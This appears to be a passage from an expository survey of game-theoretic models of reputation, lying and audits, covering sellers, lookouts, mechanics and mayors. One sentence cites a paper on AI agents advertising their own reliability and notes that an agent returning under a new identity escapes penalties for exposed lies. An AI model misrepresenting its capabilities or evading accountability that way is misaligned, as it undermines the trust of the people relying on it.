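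With the same detection rate, the gap between a seller's score and honesty is widest when the seller lies 69% of the time and has a score of 0.69. The distortion is proportionally worst for occasional liars. A seller who misrepresents 5% of lemons looks like one who misrepresents about 1%.

This can give a liar a higher score than an honest source. The seller in the model always knows what the phone is worth, but suppose another source makes honest mistakes in one report out of ten and discloses each one itself. If the platform counts these mistakes as lies, the honest source's score settles at 0.90. A source that lies 30% of the time and has a fifth of its lies detected scores 0.92.

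A receiver who knows γ can undo the distortion by solving the formula for u:

u = (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

If the platform catches 20% of lies (γ = 0.2), a score of 0.83 implies the true lying rate of one half. But a receiver can't work out γ from the record, because undetected lies are missing from it. A receiver who believed the platform caught 40% of lies would infer a lying rate of one third from the same score, and one who believed it caught 10% would infer two thirds.

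### What the seller gains from the missing lies

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main numerical example, 30% of phones are good and the detection rate is 30%. Buyers differ in risk tolerance so that the share who buy equals the probability they give to the phone being good.

An honest seller describes 30 of every 100 phones as good, buyers believe it, and it sells 30. A seller that always lies describes all 100 as good. Its score is zero, so buyers rely on the base rate of 30%, and it also sells 30.

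A seller sells the most phones in the long run by lying about half of its lemons. It then describes 65 phones as good, and its score settles at 0.77. Buyers who take this score at face value think it describes 23% of its lemons as good, so they give each phone it recommends a 65% chance of being good. It sells 65% of the 65 phones, or about 42, which is 41% more than it would sell by always lying or never lying.

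Only 30 of the 65 recommended phones, or 46%, are good. Buyers who correct for undetected lies work this out and buy 46% of the 65, which is 30 phones, so the seller no longer gains from managing the score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that this holds for every policy the seller could follow, in the limit where the score adjusts slowly. If buyers don't correct, the seller gains about 34 extra sales per 100 phones when the platform detects 5% of lies, 2 when it detects 80%, and none when it detects them all.

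Correcting for missed lies doesn't guarantee an honest seller, however. Against buyers who make this correction, the seller's best policy is to be always honest or always dishonest. Honesty is better for the seller if buyers lose more on a lemon than they gain from a good phone; otherwise, the seller does best by calling every phone good. Alarms often resemble the second case. With the losses used earlier (1 for responding and 20 for ignoring a real emergency), responding to a true alarm saves 19 and responding to a false one loses 1. A source that only wants responses would then sound the alarm every day, even if receivers knew it was doing so.

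### When building trust and spending it pays

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main simulations, the seller did best by keeping the score at or near one level, rather than building it up honestly and then cashing in, as Sobel's enemy does. Their seller can be honest until the score reaches an upper level, lie about every lemon until it drops to a lower level, and start again, but the best distance between the two levels was never more than 0.06 and was often zero. When the score adjusts slowly, no policy of any kind earns more in the long run than keeping it at a single level.

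A seller earns nothing extra by building up a score and then running it back down to where it started, because the value of a point in sales depends only on the current score. The seller gives up sales to build the score and gets the same amount back by running it down.

In the simulations, a seller who starts with a score of 0.95 and lets it fall to the best level makes about seven more sales than the long-run rate would bring, as many as 17 ordinary periods produce. This one-time gain has no effect on the average over an unlimited future, which is what the model's seller maximizes. But it may be most of the profit for somebody who takes over a trusted account and plans to abandon it, as the Germans did with some of the Soviet radio sets.

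Cycles do earn more than a constant policy when demand is seasonal. The seller builds up its score while demand rises and runs it down while demand is highest. If the value of a sale swings 50% above and below its average, the best cycle earns 5.4% more with seasons of 200 periods, 1.3% more with seasons of 400, and almost no more with seasons of 1,000. Cycles can also earn more when each switch between honesty and lying has a fixed cost, though a seller who lies at random at a steady rate never switches and so avoids the cost.

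Sobel's receiver reasons about the source's motives and stops trusting it after one lie, whereas the marketplace score follows a formula. With ρ at 5%, a detected lie lowers a score of 0.77 to 0.73, and three admissions restore it. Each buyer also appears only once and has no reason to punish the seller for what it did to others. Most importantly, every sale matters equally, so the seller has no large occasion to save its score for. When demand is seasonal, some sales matter more than others, and Sobel's pattern returns.

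The phone buyers lose because they don't allow for lies that nobody caught. A receiver could also forget, as the one in Sobel's model might, that a source with a clean record may be waiting to lie until the stakes are higher. Neither model shows how large the loss from both mistakes together would be.

### Alarms whose truth nobody learns

A phone is a lemon whether or not somebody buys it, whereas a successful response can make a true alarm look false.

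The honest source in the first worked example sounded 590 alarms over 10,000 occasions, and 95 of them were true. Suppose that for 80% of the true alarms, the villagers' arrival drives the wolf away before anyone sees it. The villagers will then count only 19 of the 590 alarms as true, or 3.2% instead of 16%. With a threshold of 5%, they would stop responding to a source they should heed, because their earlier responses had worked. Once they stayed at home, the wolves would attack in plain view and the recorded share of true alarms would rise back towards 16%, but the villagers would lose some sheep.

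Ignoring an alarm is therefore often the surest way to find out whether it was true. In a market, however, customers who ignore a seller's claim may not learn whether it was a lie. In a variant of the model where only buyers can discover a lie, the seller earns 7% to 14% more for this reason.

The villagers could leave every unresolved alarm out of the record, much as the platform leaves the score unchanged after an undetected lie. This protects an honest source but also lets a hostile one lie safely. The hostile source can tell the truth whenever somebody will be able to check, and lie only about threats that a response would be expected to prevent. For example, it can say, "They will attack tonight unless you move the guards." If the guards move and nothing happens, the villagers can't tell whether the alarm was false, so they leave it out of the record.

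A better method is to compare how likely the villagers' observations would be if the source were honest and if it were hostile. Suppose a hostile source sounds the alarm as often as the honest one but on random days, so that only 1% of its alarms are true. If 80% of real wolves are driven off unseen, the villagers find nothing after 96.8% of the honest source's alarms and 99.8% of the hostile source's. An alarm followed by nothing should therefore lower the odds that the source is honest by only 3%, and ten in a row should lower them by about a quarter. Seeing a wolf after an alarm should multiply those odds by 16.

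This method is fair to the honest source but slow to expose the hostile one. If the villagers saw every real wolf, the hostile source's reputation would fall from 0.80 to 0.20 after about 20 alarms on average, or just under a year with one occasion a day. If 80% of wolves were driven off unseen, it would take about 110 alarms, or five years.

If every response drove the wolf off unseen, the two sources would leave identical records. The villagers could not tell them apart however long they watched, so the second condition of the impermanence theorem would fail and the hostile source could keep its reputation indefinitely. The villagers would need other evidence, such as tracks in the grass or a second lookout's reports.

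## Models in which honest sources keep quiet to protect their reputation

In the models so far, honest sources always report what they see, and only hostile ones think about their reputation. But a lookout who wants the villagers to be safe also needs them to believe his later alarms, so he may keep quiet about a wolf today if reporting it would make them trust him less.

Morris built his model to explain this kind of silence. His opening example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice, so the policy maker would be more likely to think she is racist if she gave it. If she cares enough about having her good advice count on later questions, she will recommend affirmative action despite believing it is a mistake, even if she has no vanity and no fear for her job.

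An adviser who keeps quiet to protect her reputation is no longer honest, because she doesn't report what she believes, but she is still well-meaning, in that she shares the receiver's aims. In Morris's model, an adviser's reputation μ is the probability that she is well-meaning.

### A lookout who might look like an alarmist

Morris doesn't discuss emergencies, but a lookout can illustrate his model. Suppose a wolf is near on half of all evenings, and the lookout judges correctly nine times in ten. He reports "wolf" or "no wolf", and saying nothing counts as "no wolf". The villagers decide how much to prepare, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learn the truth. Their loss is the square of their error, as in the two-period example of Sobel's model, so they prepare in proportion to the probability of a wolf. A well-meaning lookout shares their losses. An alarmist wants as much preparation as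 possible, whether or not a wolf is near. There are two evenings, and the second may matter more than the first.

On the second evening, the lookout no longer has a reason to protect his reputation, so a well-meaning lookout tells the truth and an alarmist shouts. The more the villagers trust the lookout, the more they prepare when he shouts. Both types therefore want to start that evening with a good reputation.

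Suppose that well-meaning lookouts also tell the truth on the first evening and alarmists always shout, as they would if both evenings mattered equally to them. Out of 100 lookouts, 80 are well-meaning and 20 are alarmists. When a wolf is near, 72 of the well-meaning lookouts and all 20 alarmists shout, so a true alarm lowers a lookout's reputation, μ, from 0.80 to 72/92, or 0.78. When no wolf is near, 8 well-meaning lookouts shout by mistake along with the 20 alarmists, so a false alarm lowers μ to 8/28, or 0.29. Only well-meaning lookouts ever stay silent, so silence raises μ to 1, even if a wolf then kills the sheep.

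The lookout's reputation fell even though he was right to shout. Morris proves that this happens in every equilibrium in which the advice is at all informative. If alarmists shouted no more often than other lookouts, shouting would not hurt their reputation, and they would shout all the time. So alarmists must shout more often than the others, which makes any alarm some evidence of alarmism. A wolf's arrival weakens that evidence but never turns the alarm into evidence against alarmism.

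A well-meaning lookout who sees a wolf can either warn the villagers so that they prepare tonight, or stay silent and have their full trust tomorrow. The last column of the table shows how many times more tomorrow must matter to him than tonight before he prefers silence.

| Reputation before the report | After a true alarm | After a false alarm | After silence | Importance of the second evening at which he stops reporting wolves truthfully |
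|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 | 8 times the first |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1 | 14 times |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1 | 42 times |

A lookout whom the villagers already doubt is the first to keep quiet, because he has the most to gain from winning their trust. These multiples come from an example in which wolves are common and a missed wolf does no more harm than a false alarm, so they don't apply to real emergencies.

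### How the silence spreads

Once the second evening matters more than this, the lookout may still report some of the wolves he sees. But as well-meaning lookouts withhold more alarms, a larger share of the remaining alarms comes from alarmists. Raising an alarm then damages the lookout's reputation more, and the villagers respond to it less, so withholding one also does less harm.

Alarmists also have less reason to shout, and some begin to report "no wolf" to look well-meaning. If the second evening matters enough, both types send the same messages whatever they have seen, so the villagers learn nothing about wolves or the lookout. Morris shows that this is then the only equilibrium.

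Honest sources keep quiet about matters that are small compared with what is still to come. A lookout who sees the whole flock in danger has little reason to save his reputation for later, and Morris observes that reputation distorts advice exactly when the distortion does the least harm. This suggests that an honest source will probably report an obvious catastrophe but may keep quiet about early signs of one, such as tracks near the fold, if they look too minor to risk his reputation on.

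It also assumes that the lookout values his reputation only for the villagers' sake. Morris's results for the first evening hold whatever the lookout's reason for valuing it, including ambition or pay. A lookout who would lose his post if people thought he was an alarmist may keep quiet about even a very large danger, because the villagers would bear the loss of the sheep.

### What would make the lookout speak

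Honest lookouts keep quiet only if the villagers suspect a bias in one known direction. Sobel's enemy has no such bias, so a true report never makes a source look more like him. If the villagers worried equally about lookouts who exaggerate dangers and lookouts who play them down, an alarm would look no worse than silence, and truthful reporting would again be an equilibrium. Morris warns that this remedy is fragile because, with more than two possible reports, sources would tend to choose reports near the middle of the range to avoid both suspicions.

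The model also needs a lookout who makes mistakes and can't prove what he saw. If he never erred, the villagers could treat any false report as proof of bad motives, and both types would tell the truth if they cared enough about the future. The same would hold if he could show them afterwards what he had seen. A lookout who likes telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to speak. Morris rules out payment for accuracy and advance commitments by the villagers, either of which would change the lookout's incentives.

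The villagers could also forget the first evening, so that the lookout had nothing to fear from raising an alarm. But they would then lose the benefits of a record, which makes some alarmists tell the truth and helps the villagers tell the types apart. Morris finds that either policy can be better. If the first evening matters more to the villagers than the second, well-meaning lookouts will tell the truth even when a record is kept, so the villagers should keep one. The villagers gain nothing from a record if the second evening matters so much that first reports carry no information.

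### A source that wants to seem well informed

The experts in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) are unbiased and want a reputation for ability, that is, for having good information. The evaluator compares each report with what happened, so a missed emergency damages an expert's reputation as much as a false alarm. Experts still keep quiet when emergencies are rare.

In the simplest version, there are two states and two reports, and experts don't know how able they are. An expert gains reputation by being right and loses it by being wrong, so he sends whichever report is more likely to be right. He reports what he saw only if the prior probability of each state is at least the average expert's error rate. For example, a lookout who is right 90% of the time will be truthful if the chance of a wolf, before he looks, is between 10% and 90%.

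If wolves come on 1% of evenings, this lookout's sightings are right only about 8% of the time, so he is much more likely to look competent if he says "no wolf". The villagers know he would say this whatever he saw, so they learn nothing from it. Yet his sighting would be worth a response, because 8% is above the 5% threshold used earlier. He would report such rare wolves truthfully only if he were wrong less than 1% of the time.

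Unlike Morris's lookout, who stays quiet about a wolf he believes is there, this lookout thinks there is probably no wolf and stays quiet about a small chance of one that was still worth acting on.

Most experts have more to report than a yes or a no. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, experts can almost never reveal everything they know. In their main examples, experts want to shade their reports towards what everybody already expects, because an extreme prediction suggests poor information. The evaluator allows for this shading, so the expert can convey only a coarse message, such as whether the signal was above or below the expected value.

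These experts keep quiet because the prior is strong and they want to be right as often as possible. Evidence strong enough to outweigh the prior removes the problem, and paying experts directly for truthful reports can too. It also helps if experts know their own ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, such experts always convey some information. Consulting more experts doesn't change what each has reason to say, as long as their signals are independent and each still cares about reputation in the same way.

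### The mechanic nobody hires

In the two models above, the receiver keeps listening even if the reports become worthless. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the receiver can leave, and the source's wish to look good then destroys everything the two could have gained from dealing with each other.

The source is a car mechanic. Each motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one and gets 0 by staying away. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not which ones the cars needed.

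Suppose the chance that the mechanic is bad starts at 1%. If good mechanics were always truthful, each new engine would double the odds that this one is bad. Motorists would stay away once the probability passed two thirds, which takes eight new engines in a row. A good mechanic who has fitted seven in a row therefore has reason to do a tune-up on the next car even if it needs a new engine. This is the wrong repair, but it proves that he is good because a bad mechanic would never do it. If customers always return to a mechanic who has proved himself, he gains from this whenever he values each period at more than 75% of the one before.

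The next motorist can work out that after seven engine replacements, even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. A tune-up is right only half the time, so motorists would lose 0.5 on average by hiring him, and they stay away. A good mechanic then avoids replacing a seventh engine, so motorists stay away after six. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, follows this reasoning back to the start, where nobody hires the mechanic, however small the initial suspicion. If customers don't always return to a mechanic who has proved himself, he may get some work, but his average payoff still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

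Here, a new engine corresponds to an alarm. A safety inspector would be in a similar position if clients dropped anyone who ordered too many shutdowns. Once the clients had left, the inspector would have no more inspections through which to clear their name.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the conditions behind this collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and any conduct good enough to attract them must sometimes produce a signal that looks bad. The source must also be able to make that signal rarer by serving customers worse. Telling later customers whether each repair worked doesn't help unless the information is perfectly accurate. The collapse doesn't occur if customers can fully observe the mechanic's conduct, including what he would have done with a different car.

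A mechanic could also prove himself by giving customers money, but only if the gift is large enough to make a visit worthwhile even when he does nothing but tune-ups. The relationship can also survive if customers think he is likely enough to be a type who always does the right repair. Ely and colleagues find that a small chance of this is seldom enough. When both this type and bad mechanics are rare, the honest type must be far more common than the bad one for the relationship to survive.

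Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when customers also have long-run aims. A motorist who will return many times has reason to keep testing a mechanic whom a one-time visitor would abandon. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers see only recent repairs. This removes the problem only when memory is so short that customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

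### When to make a prediction

A source can also choose when to speak. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov 2026) models an analyst who may make one prediction about an event before its outcome becomes public. An expert may privately learn the outcome before then, while a quack learns nothing but can still guess. The analyst knows which type he is, and he cares about his reputation for expertise both before and after the outcome is known.

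In a small example of this pattern, half of all analysts are experts, the outcome is equally likely to be good or bad, and there are two periods. An expert has an even chance of learning the outcome in the first period. If he doesn't, he has an even chance of learning it in the second. The analyst's payoff in each period is the square of the odds that he is an expert, so a very high reputation is worth much more than a fairly high one.

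In equilibrium, 50% of experts and about 52% of quacks make a prediction in the first period. An analyst's reputation falls from 50% to 48.8% if he predicts then and rises to 51.3% if he stays silent. Predicting only in the second period lowers it to 47.3%, while staying silent in both periods raises it to 56.0%. When the outcome becomes known, a correct early prediction raises his reputation to 65.6% and a correct late one raises it to 64.2%. A wrong prediction reduces it to zero, because experts make predictions only when they know the outcome.

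A correct early prediction must earn more in the end than a late one, or an expert who knows the outcome would wait. But that reward would also draw every quack into guessing early unless waiting brought some other benefit, which is why silence raises reputation in the meantime and predictions lower it.

Nobody suppresses the truth in these equilibria. Experts accept a temporary loss of reputation because they are sure the outcome will prove them right, and early predictions are more informative than later ones. A warning can still be informative even if the analyst's reputation dips after it, because the dip means only that guessers are slightly more likely than experts to have spoken.

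Predictions can be spread over several dates only if the highest reputations bring large rewards. Smirnov and Starkov show that if each further gain in reputation, measured in odds, is worth less than the last, analysts may all make their predictions on a single date, and a prediction can raise the analyst's reputation.

The experts' willingness to speak also depends on the outcome becoming public while they can still gain from it. If a successful response prevents the event, or if the receiver dismisses the expert during the dip in reputation, the expert never gets the later reward. An expert who expected this would do better to say nothing.

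### Scoring false alarms and ignoring missed emergencies

Many receivers count a source's false alarms but not the emergencies it failed to report, so the source can keep a perfect record by never sounding the alarm.

The honest source in the first worked example sounded 495 false alarms over 10,000 occasions and caught 95 of the 100 emergencies. If each response lost the receiver 1 and each emergency that got no response lost it 20, a receiver who acted on every alarm would lose 690. With a source that never spoke, the receiver would lose 2,000. A receiver who replaced whichever source had the most false alarms would keep the silent one, which would reduce false alarms to zero but nearly triple the receiver's losses.

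Adding credit for true alarms helps, but credit equal to the penalty for a false alarm is too little. A source that gains one point for a true alarm and loses one for a false alarm will speak only when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. To lower this cutoff to the receiver's threshold of 5%, the credit for a true alarm and the penalty for a missed emergency must together be 19 times the penalty for a false alarm. Ottaviani and Sørensen's lookout similarly stays silent because a false alarm and a missed emergency hurt his reputation equally.

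A receiver who reasons correctly can also end up with one-sided scoring. In the lookout version of Morris's model, the villagers correctly raise the lookout's reputation to 1 if he stays silent before an attack, because an alarmist would have shouted. They go wrong only if they take that reputation as evidence that he will warn them next time. They need one record of whether a source exaggerates and another of whether it reports what it sees.

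The second record is harder to keep. After an attack without a warning, the villagers know that the lookout was silent, but not whether he missed the wolf or chose not to report it. A log of what he saw each evening, written at the time and open to later inspection, would help only if he couldn't leave the wolf out of it too. An independent record of what was visible from his post would be better evidence.

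## Models of what the receiver can do: punish, start small, audit

In most of the models so far, the receiver uses the record to work out what kind of source it has. A record can also matter when the receiver already knows this. Suppose everybody agrees that a source will lie whenever it gains by lying. Receivers then learn nothing new about its motives from its past reports, but if they stop believing it after a lie, it may no longer gain by lying. The receiver therefore needs to know how much the source would lose if nobody believed it.

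### The threat of disbelief

Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, give the example of a construction firm that needs a mayor's permission for each project. A third of the projects are good for the city. The mayor gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 1 by approving a bad one, so she approves only if the project is at least as likely to be good as bad. The firm knows which projects are good but gains 1 from every approval, so it is biased in one direction, like the shepherd boy.

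If the firm and the mayor deal with each other only once, the firm recommends every project and the mayor ignores it. Now suppose that the firm proposes a project in every term, each time to a new mayor who can see all its earlier recommendations and how the projects turned out. The mayors believe the firm until it recommends a bad project, and never again after that. Let δ be the value the firm puts today on a gain of 1 next term. An honest firm wins approval a third of the time, so the mayors' future trust is worth δ/(3(1 − δ)) to it. A lie brings 1 now and loses all of that, so the firm stays honest if

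1 ≤ δ / (3(1 − δ))

which holds when δ is at least 0.75.

No party can gain by abandoning this arrangement alone. Once the mayors ignore the firm, it has no reason to tell the truth, so they are right to keep ignoring it. But the arrangement works only if nobody knows which project will be the last. If everybody knew, the firm would lie about that project, and the threat would then fail for the project before it, and so on back to the first, as it did for Kreps and Wilson's monopolist.

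If the mayors discover only a share γ of lies, the right-hand side shrinks to γ times its former value. With a fifth of lies discovered, δ must be at least 0.94. The threat also fails when the firm can gain too much from a single lie. At δ = 0.9, future trust is worth three times the firm's usual gain, so the firm will lie about a bad project that unexpectedly offers it more than that. The firm, though never mistaken for a friend, then gives up future trust for a large immediate gain, much as Sobel's enemy does.

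The firm must also keep the same name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) contains a similar calculation for networks of AI agents that advertise their own reliability, in which the loss from exposure grows with the detection rate and the agent's patience. It assumes that agents keep their identities, because an agent that can return under a new name and be believed again loses nothing when caught.

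### Why the receiver may not carry out the threat

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that people punish a lie by never believing the liar again. They cite the saying "Fool me once, shame on you" and a German proverb with almost the same moral as the fable. A parent may threaten never to believe a child again but won't want to follow through, because after the lie both would be better off starting again. If either proposes forgetting the lie, the other should agree, and a child who expects this has little to fear from lying.

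Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for "weakly renegotiation-proof" arrangements, which never lead to a point where both parties would rather switch to another stage of the same arrangement. Permanent disbelief fails this test because both parties would rather return to the truthful stage.

Their theorem has two main conditions. The receiver must have a single best action in each state, different from its best action in any other state, and the source must sometimes prefer the receiver to act as if the state were different. Under these conditions, at any level of patience, the receiver's payoff in any renegotiation-proof arrangement is at least a fixed amount below what it would get by hearing the truth and acting on it.

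A punishment hurts the source, so it can last only if the receiver does at least as well during the punishment as in normal times. Otherwise both would want to end it. A receiver that normally hears the truth and makes full use of it already has its best possible outcome, so any punishment would make it worse off. It can punish without loss only if it gives something up in normal times.

In the paper's simplest example, retold here with the fable's characters, a wolf is near on a third of evenings. The villagers score 1 whenever they rightly come or rightly stay at home, and the boy scores 1 whenever they come. The villagers would average 1 if they always learned the truth and acted on it, and 2/3 if they ignored him. In a renegotiation-proof arrangement, they can approach an average of at most 5/6. They do this by coming whenever he reports a wolf, and also on a quarter of the evenings when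 he truthfully reports none, which gives him company on half of all evenings. If he lies, they respond to only half of his later alarms, even though he has gone back to telling the truth. They still average 5/6, so they have no reason to forgive him early, and he can't get company on more than half of the evenings by lying.

So the villagers keep the boy honest by making some unnecessary trips when he reports no wolf, and by ignoring some alarms that they know are true. They lose a lot this way when the alarms are about real emergencies. Suppose that a wolf comes on one evening in a hundred, and that the villagers lose 1 from an unnecessary trip and 19 more from missing a wolf than from responding to it. By the same method, they would have to turn out on about 16% of the evenings when the boy reports no wolf. Over 100 evenings they would lose about 16, compared with 19 if they never came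 at all, so most of the value of an honest lookout would be gone.

Kivinen and Kuzmics also give an example in which the receiver does reach its best outcome, because it can punish a lie at no loss to itself. It has other actions that are just as good for it but very bad for the source. This suggests that receivers should keep some penalty other than disbelief. If the villagers can dock the boy's pay for a false alarm, they don't have to punish him by ignoring the next one.

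The objection applies when two parties deal with each other for a long time and the receiver has no other source of information. It is weaker against Best and Quigley's mayors. Any one mayor would like the firm to be honest with her, but she can't make her successors forgive it, and the firm would lie to her again unless it expected them to trust it.

### Letting the stakes grow

The parties can also begin with small matters and move on to larger ones. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show when this is the best arrangement, but in their model the receiver is the one who may have hidden motives. In one example, a manufacturer knows the state of demand and recommends prices to a retailer, who may share the manufacturer's aims or secretly prefer a different price. The manufacturer tells the truth as long as the retailer has always acted as an unbiased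 one would. The first departure reveals the bias, and the manufacturer gives no useful advice afterwards.

A biased retailer will follow the advice for now if future information is valuable enough. When the possible conflict is large and the retailer's starting reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both parties therefore starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Because a biased retailer still departs from the advice some of the time, following it improves a retailer's reputation.

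In Sobel's model, by contrast, a large later stake makes a clean record weaker evidence of honesty. Growing stakes encourage early good behavior in both models, but they also keep people with bad motives in the relationship longer. This is a problem for a receiver facing a hostile source, but not for the manufacturer, who does better by informing even a biased retailer than by staying silent.

In the earlier two-period example, starting small does not help the receiver against an enemy. Suppose the source's starting reputation is still 0.40 and a total stake of 6 is divided between the two reports. The receiver loses 1.42 on average if the stakes are equal, 1.44 if they are 1 and then 5, and 1.48 if the second is twenty times the first. It would lose 1.50 by ignoring the source. Starting small makes more sense when both sides gain from communicating.

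### Checking some of the reports

The threat of disbelief deters only lies that might be discovered, and a receiver can discover more of them by checking. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the mayors learn the truth about a project only if they inspect it. Inspecting a third of the recommended projects at random is then enough, by the inequality above, to keep the firm honest about ordinary projects.

Lukyanov's *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (2025) studies a model in which each check lowers the receiver's payoff and the source can see whether the receiver checked. Both have reputations, because the receiver estimates how likely the source is to be honest and the source estimates how likely the receiver is to be vigilant. In equilibrium, the receiver checks when its trust in the source is low enough, and the source deceives only when it thinks the receiver is unlikely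 to be vigilant.

In a simplified benchmark, Lukyanov finds that the receiver needs to check a share (1 − δ)/δ of reports to make a self-interested source indifferent between telling the truth and deceiving. This is 11% when δ is 0.9 and about 5% when it is 0.95. The firm needs more inspections because an honest firm wins approval only a third of the time and so has less to lose. In both cases, a more patient source needs fewer checks.

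In Lukyanov's model, the receiver checks less often as the source passes more checks, and discovered lies cluster after bursts of checking. The receiver doesn't have to end the relationship when it catches a lie, because a temporary, public punishment can deter lying equally well. This matters if the receiver has no other source of warnings.

Reducing checks as trust grows makes sense in this model because the source gains the same amount from every lie. It would be dangerous if the stakes rose over time, because a hostile source could pass the early checks and wait to lie until checks were rare. The receiver should then base the number of checks on the size of the claim as well as the source's record. But checking afterwards will not deter a lie that is worth more to the source than all later trust, so the receiver has to check very large claims before acting on them.

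The model also defines a vigilant receiver strictly, as one who checks every report. The first time a receiver accepts a report unchecked, the source therefore knows that the receiver isn't vigilant. This means the model can't represent a receiver known for checking one report in ten, although that is the kind of reputation most inspectors have the resources to maintain. A check must also be able to establish the truth, which may be impossible if the villagers' arrival drove the wolf away.

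### What the public record shows

Best and Quigley's firm would do better if it could commit to recommending every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project would then be as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough for the mayor to approve it. The firm would win approval for two thirds of its projects instead of one third, and the mayors would gain nothing on average.

With a complete public record, even a very patient firm can't profit from this policy. If either lying or telling the truth were better for the firm, it would always do that, so it will lie about only half of the bad projects only if the two are equally good. Each lie must therefore lose the firm as much in later trust as it gains immediately. This means a firm that by chance never lied would do just as well as one that lied half the time. But the firm that never lied would win approval only for good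 projects, so neither can average more than one third. The occasional lies only lead to periods when the mayors ignore the firm, which are bad for both sides.

Best and Quigley describe a device that removes these periods. Before each recommendation, the firm privately sees the result of a coin toss, which everyone else learns after the mayor has decided. The firm promises to recommend a bad project only if the coin lands heads. The mayor can't tell whether a recommendation is a lie, but later mayors can confirm that the firm lied only when the coin allowed it, so they have nothing to punish. The firm can then get its two thirds. This makes the firm's promises more credible without helping the mayors, who would have gained an average of one third from full honesty.

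Best and Quigley (2017) prove in *Persuasion for the Long Run* that, without such a device, a patient source can do as well as one that binds itself in advance only if receivers see the truth perfectly afterwards and the source's best policy involves no random lying. In the published version, they show that a record of coarse summary statistics, which is common online, can also prevent the damaging periods of disbelief.

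In one method from the 2016 draft, a mediator passes on the source's reports, reviews them over a long window, and suspends trust for a time if too many seem to have been false. Best and Quigley compare this with eBay's practice of grading sellers on feedback over a fixed period. Receivers must not know how far through the window the source is, because an impatient source would tell most of its lies near the start, and receivers who knew the window had just begun would ignore it.

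Judging a source over many reports protects an honest one that makes mistakes. Suppose an honest lookout is wrong one evening in ten. If the villagers stopped listening after his first false report, they would probably do so within a week. If they stopped only after more than 130 false reports in 1,000 evenings, he would have about one chance in a thousand of being punished. A lookout who also lied on 10% of evenings would almost certainly exceed that limit, but one who told just 20 lies would have a better than 90% chance of staying within it. If he could choose the evenings, those lies might be about the largest dangers, which a count that treats every report equally would not show.

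### What a source gains by being honest part of the time

Arcaklioglu and Eksin's phone seller gained nothing from partial honesty once buyers allowed for undetected lies. But a patient source can benefit from partial honesty if receivers are unsure what kind of source they have. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, give the example of a health agency that issues warnings about an infectious disease. The agency always wants people to take precautions, but people want to take them only when the risk is high.

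Suppose the risk is high a third of the time. People initially think there is some chance, perhaps a small one, that the agency follows a fixed policy of warning them whenever the risk is high and on 40% of other occasions. Warnings under this policy are right 56% of the time, so people would take precautions whenever they were warned, which is 60% of the time. A self-interested but very patient agency can get close to this 60% by building a reputation for following the policy. If it were fully honest and warned only when the risk was high, people would take precautions only 33% of the time.

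The firm with a complete public record couldn't do this because the only way to punish it for a lie was through periods of disbelief, which are wasteful. When the agency lies, its reputation falls, and it can repair the damage by telling the truth.

In the equilibrium that is best for a self-interested agency, it lies whenever it can once its reputation is very high, and people believe it anyway. When its reputation is lower, it lies only some of the time. In Mathevet and colleagues' computations, with rare exceptions, this agency was less likely to tell the truth the better its reputation was. A better reputation is still good reason to think that an agency follows the fixed policy.

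Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, finds similar gains when receivers know that every possible source is tempted to lie. Sources differ only in how uncomfortable lying makes them, which receivers can't see. With the same one-third chance of high risk, a source known to feel no discomfort can persuade receivers at most 33% of the time. If receivers think its discomfort might be half as large as its gain from a successful lie, the same source, if very patient, can get an average payoff of up to 0.53, where 1 would mean persuading them every time. As the largest discomfort they consider possible approaches the full gain, this limit approaches 0.67. The limits don't depend on how likely receivers think that largest discomfort is, as long as they don't rule it out.

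These are the highest payoffs the source could get, and it may get much less in other equilibria. To reach them, the source repeatedly damages its reputation and rebuilds it, while receivers learn about the source only slowly. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) finds the same pattern in a model where every seller is tempted to cut quality. In the seller's best equilibria, the long-run ratio of good to bad service is exactly the one at which buyers are just willing to trust, except for the seller types with the highest and lowest costs of good service. Buyers gain nothing on average at that ratio. A receiver that trusts any source whose record is barely good enough may therefore find that the source has kept its record at exactly that level.

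### A reputation for keeping one's word

Some claims are about what the source itself will do, such as a promise to send help or a threat to attack. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that announces the quality it will provide before a customer decides whether to buy. An honest firm chooses its announcements for profit but always does what it announces, while an opportunistic firm can break its word. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word.

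Even an honest firm may do badly if customers believe that promises of high quality come mainly from opportunists, because making such a promise then damages its reputation. The firm may therefore announce low quality and sell nothing, much as Morris's lookout stays silent to avoid looking like an alarmist. Because it never promises high quality, it never gets the chance to prove the customers wrong.

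This trap disappears if the firm sometimes has no choice, as when an inspection forces it to provide high quality or illness prevents it from doing so. Honest firms then make every kind of announcement occasionally, so any announcement can do only limited damage to a firm's reputation. Each time customers doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, they have reason to trust it more, and they can doubt it only a limited number of times. A patient firm is then sure to earn nearly as much as if it could commit to the best fixed action in each situation.

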